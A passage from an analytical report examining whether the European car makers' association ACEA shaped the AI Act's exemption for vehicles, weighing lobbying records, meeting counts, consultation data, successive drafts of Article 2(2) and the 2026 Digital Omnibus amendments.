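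On 10 April, ACEA also signed BSA's *Joint Industry Statement on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), mostly alongside technology lobbies. Of the fifteen signatories, only ACEA represents a manufacturing industry. The signatories backed Parliament's amendment to merge the two sections and wanted more time before companies had to label AI-generated content. BSA and ITI signed too, so eight of the fourteen organisations from February 2023 signed at least one of the two statements in 2026.

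Cars were already in Section B, so the merger would not have changed their position. It could still have helped car makers as buyers of factory machinery, and their own exemption would have been harder to single out for removal if a dozen other product laws shared it. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* reports that machinery left the Act's direct scope under the amendment agreed in May 2026.

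## Meetings, spending and successive drafts: the evidence of influence

ACEA declared lobbying costs of €2.5 million to €2.75 million for 2020, the year before the Commission proposed the AI Act. It also declared 19 lobbyists, equivalent to 13 full-time staff, and 16 people with passes to the European Parliament. LobbyFacts' *Association des Constructeurs Européens d'Automobiles (ACEA)* takes these figures from the Transparency Register, the EU's public register of lobbying organisations. LobbyFacts warns that the spending and staff numbers are unusually high and that ACEA may have overstated them.

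ACEA clearly had the staff and access to lobby on the AI Act, but the share of its lobbying that concerned AI is unknown. Its register entry names about thirty subjects, including exhaust emissions, batteries, road charging and trade agreements, and AI is one of six under the digital heading. LobbyFacts counts 161 meetings with the Commission, and these also cover everything ACEA lobbies on. Since 2014 the Commission has required its most senior people to publish their meetings, so the total probably spans several years. LobbyFacts could not keep its data current after the register changed format in September 2021, five months after the AI Act proposal. Most of the 161 meetings therefore probably took place before the negotiations began.

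Searching meeting records for "AI" could miss some relevant meetings. ACEA wanted vehicle law to govern the AI in cars, so a meeting about approving self-driving cars could have mattered more to it than one about the AI Act, and the title of such a meeting might not mention AI.

### Contacts that left no public record

Many lobbying contacts did not have to appear in any record. *The Elephant in the Room*, written for Transparency International EU by Teixeira, Hinds and Pearson (2022), analysed 28,344 meetings that members of the European Parliament (MEPs) published between July 2019 and June 2022. Parliament required publication only from committee chairs, rapporteurs (who draft its position on a law) and shadow rapporteurs (who follow the law for the other political groups). They had to publish only meetings about the laws for which they had that role, and many ignored this duty. Other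 MEPs could choose whether to publish, and most did not. Assistants and the political groups' policy advisers had no disclosure duty.

The Commission's rule on publishing meetings applied to commissioners and high-level officials, so neither side had to publish anything when a lobbyist met the more junior staff who worked on a text. Neither institution's rules covered national ministries, although ministers and diplomats negotiate the Council's position. Volkswagen and Renault are so important to their home economies that ministries in Berlin and Paris are obvious places for them to lobby.

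The only record of ACEA's input to the transport committee's draft opinion is the list of contributors that the rapporteur, Josianne Cutajar, attached to it.

### Meeting counts and a study of preferences

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, published the most systematic count of AI meetings in *Byte by byte*. The count used MEPs' published meetings, which the transparency project Parltrack collected on 12 October 2023. Of the 12,924 meetings held in 2023, researchers classed 277 as AI meetings because their title or related-subject field mentioned AI. Companies and trade associations accounted for 185 of these, or two-thirds, up from 56% in 2019 to 2022. They also accounted for 84 of the 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023.

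Google, Microsoft and the American Chamber of Commerce met MEPs most often. Meetings peaked at 67 in March 2023, when Parliament's negotiators proposed obligations for general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Google later compared the planned rules for the most advanced models to focusing on how a car is produced instead of crash-testing it.

*Byte by byte* does not name ACEA. Corporate Europe Observatory's earlier investigation, *The lobbying ghost in the machine*, also concentrates on American technology companies. ACEA may still have attended some of the 185 industry meetings, because Corporate Europe Observatory was investigating big technology companies and named mainly the heaviest lobbyists. Its keyword method would also have missed meetings labelled "automated driving". The counts still suggest that ACEA was not among the lobbyists who met MEPs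 most often about AI, at least in the meetings that MEPs chose or were obliged to publish.

The Commission's public consultation on its 2020 White Paper provides a different kind of evidence. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) analyses 505 of the 1,216 responses, excluding those from private citizens, organisations outside the EU and respondents who did not identify themselves. Businesses and business associations sent 201 of the 505. The Commission had asked respondents to rate the importance of certain worries about AI and of mandatory requirements on matters such as training data, record-keeping and human oversight. The researchers averaged each respondent's answers into two scores from 1 to 5.

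Businesses scored 3.92 for concern, against 4.39 for academic institutions and 4.60 for non-governmental organisations. They scored 4.18 for the importance of mandatory requirements, against 4.54 and 4.72. So businesses wanted lighter rules than the other two groups, but still rated mandatory requirements as important. ACEA's call for a "light-touch approach" later that year fits this pattern.

The study provides little evidence about car makers specifically. Only 22 of the 201 businesses were in manufacturing and industry, and Tallberg and colleagues are cautious about generalising because the respondents chose to take part. The scores also measure how strict a respondent wanted the rules to be, not which law should contain them. A car maker could have given human oversight the full five points and still wanted the requirement in type-approval law. Because the consultation closed in June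 2020, ten months before the proposal, the answers can't show whether businesses got what they initially wanted.

### Vehicles in the successive drafts

If ACEA changed the law during the negotiations, the change should be visible in the successive versions of Article 2(2), which exempts vehicles from the Act's direct duties.

| Version | AI in vehicles that it exempts | Provisions that still apply |
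|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | High-risk AI that is a safety component or a product in its own right | Article 84, the Commission's periodic review |
| Council general approach, December 2022 | AI that is high-risk because of the product safety rules | Article 84, plus the sandbox rules once vehicle law includes the AI requirements |
| Parliament's position, June 2023 | As in the proposal | Article 84 |
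| Final Act, 2024 | AI that is high-risk under Article 6(1) | Articles 6(1), 102 to 109 and 112, plus the sandbox rules on the Council's condition |

A sandbox is a scheme in which companies develop and test AI under a regulator's supervision before selling it. The longer list of provisions in the final Act does not place a heavier burden on car makers, because none of those provisions requires them to manage risks or check training data. Article 6(1) only classifies systems, Articles 102 to 109 amend other laws, and Article 112 is the new number for the Commission's review.

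The final Act also kept the indirect route. Article 107 makes the same change to the EU's vehicle approval regulation as Article 80 of the proposal, and Article 109 makes the same change to the General Safety Regulation as Article 82 of the proposal. The gaps in the proposal remained, including the one for emergency braking in ordinary cars.

One change may even have narrowed the exemption. The proposal exempted high-risk AI that was a safety component of a vehicle, regardless of why it was high-risk. The final Act exempts only AI that is high-risk under the product safety rules in Article 6(1). Software that infers a driver's emotions could be high-risk under Annex III instead, and would then probably have to meet the Act's requirements directly. This should not affect drowsiness detection, because recital 18 does not treat fatigue as an emotion.

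ACEA had contributed to Cutajar's draft opinion, so comparing the draft with the final Act is a small test of ACEA's influence. In the recital on vehicle law, Cutajar proposed replacing the Commission's word "interfering" with "overlapping", but the final Act kept "interfering".

### What governments wrote in autumn 2021

Industry could also have worked through national governments. The General Secretariat of the Council (2021) compiled written comments from seventeen of them in *Artificial Intelligence Act - Consolidated table of comments*. Germany, home to Volkswagen and BMW, was not among them. The Council also removed some passages before releasing the table.

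The published comments on Article 2(2) show little sign of a campaign for cars. Poland, which did not mention cars, asked whether AI in rail, air transport and farm equipment would really fall outside the Act until the Commission's review, and called for "a clear decision". Denmark wanted Article 2(2) to reflect the third-party assessment condition for high-risk AI. *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), a supplementary table for Hungary, Ireland and France, has no remark beside the paragraph.

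In a preliminary general comment on the Act's scope, Finland used a car as an example. It pointed out that the same image recognition technology could identify members of ethnic minorities or help a vehicle distinguish a pedestrian from a plastic bag, and it wanted "neutral or beneficial uses" kept out of the high-risk category. This is a weak argument about cars, because the failure of a useful pedestrian detector can still kill someone.

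The Czech government came closest to ACEA's argument. It doubted that the EU needed one AI law for all industries and wanted to prevent "any duplications". It listed transport among the policies affected, but also health, employment, education and law enforcement, so its objection went well beyond cars.

### Two explanations for the exemption

The case for ACEA's influence rests mainly on timing. ACEA asked for a sectoral approach in late 2020, and the suppliers' association CLEPA in effect did the same. The Commission proposed something close to this approach in April 2021, and the exemption stayed in every later version.

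Commission official Kilian Gross presented the proposal to national delegates in September 2021. His slides, *Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act* (Gross, 2021), described the AI Act as a law of the New Legislative Framework type. The laws in Section B put technical solutions in the legislation itself, not in standards, and give public bodies a stronger role before a product goes on sale. The Commission explained that the Act would not apply directly because these "regulatory logics" differ.

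That reasoning applies to drones, ships' navigation equipment, safety-critical railway components, tractors and mopeds as well as cars. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the final Act's full title, which lists the laws for all these products among those it amends. ACEA had no obvious reason to seek an exemption for trains. Each industry might have lobbied for its own exemption, but a single legal distinction explains more simply why they all received the same treatment.

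The products that stayed in Section A also suggest that lobbying did not decide which products went on which list. Makers of medical devices and machinery campaigned against duplication throughout the negotiations, with more detailed complaints than ACEA is known to have made, yet the 2024 Act still applied to their products directly. This is better evidence about the period after April 2021 than about the months before it, when the Commission was drawing up the two lists.

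Lobbying and legal reasoning may also both have shaped the text. Officials may have learned from car makers why type-approval fits badly with the AI Act, or ACEA may have made them more confident in a choice they already favoured. An internal Commission draft that treated cars like machinery, followed by a meeting with ACEA and a changed text, would be strong evidence of influence, but the public drafts begin too late to show whether this happened.

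ACEA could also have helped to protect the exemption after April 2021. Its role would matter more if Parliament or the Council had tried to remove the exemption, but both kept it in their official positions. On present evidence, the Commission's explanation accounts for the exemption better than ACEA's lobbying does.

### The Digital Omnibus and the position in 2026

The EU revised the AI Act in 2026 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to its digital laws. ACEA's *Digital Omnibus*, a position paper from March 2026, contains six recommendations, all on data protection and privacy and none on the AI Act. Some could still help companies that develop AI. ACEA wanted private companies to be able to reuse personal data for scientific research with commercial aims. It also wanted an exception to the consent rules for data stored in users' devices, including connected cars, where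 the purpose was road safety or improving vehicles. Developers of driving software could plausibly train on such data.

ACEA's known demands on the AI Act itself are those in the two joint statements it signed that spring, on Section A products and the labelling of AI-generated content.

The signatories got part of what they wanted in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July. It moved machinery to Section B. For products still in Section A, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where sectoral law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act, so that particular duties under the Act can be limited. Companies whose generative AI was on the market before 2 August 2026 got four more months to comply with the labelling rules. The legislators did not accept the general complaint about double regulation. They said in recital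 37 that the AI Act complements product law "without duplicating" it, but conceded in recital 42 that there might be overlaps for machinery.

Car makers also gained a few things. Under a new Article 60a, member states may allow high-risk AI from Section B products to be tested in real-world conditions. The definition of a safety component is narrower, and excludes AI used solely for convenience, user assistance or performance optimisation where safety is not involved. The Commission's duty under the vehicle laws covers only AI safety components, so the narrower definition reduces what the Commission has to consider. But AI still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, so VDA's example of the malfunctioning voice assistant could still cause an argument.

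The transport partnership ERTICO seems to have misread the consequences for cars. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* gives vehicle safety components as an example of products for which high-risk obligations begin on 2 August 2028. That date applies to products in Section A, and Article 2(2) still exempts cars from those obligations.

The sectoral approach is stricter for machinery makers than for car makers. The Commission must write AI requirements into machinery law, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, an explanatory page on the changes, these must reflect the AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. For cars, the Commission only has to take the main requirements into account, and it has no deadline.

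The legislators also fixed the indirect route for aviation by extending the Commission's duty to seven more articles of aviation law, so that it would fully cover the AI requirements. They left a similar gap in vehicle law, and it is unclear whether car makers asked for this or nobody raised it. The 2026 regulation does not amend either of the main vehicle laws, so it adds no AI requirements to type-approval.
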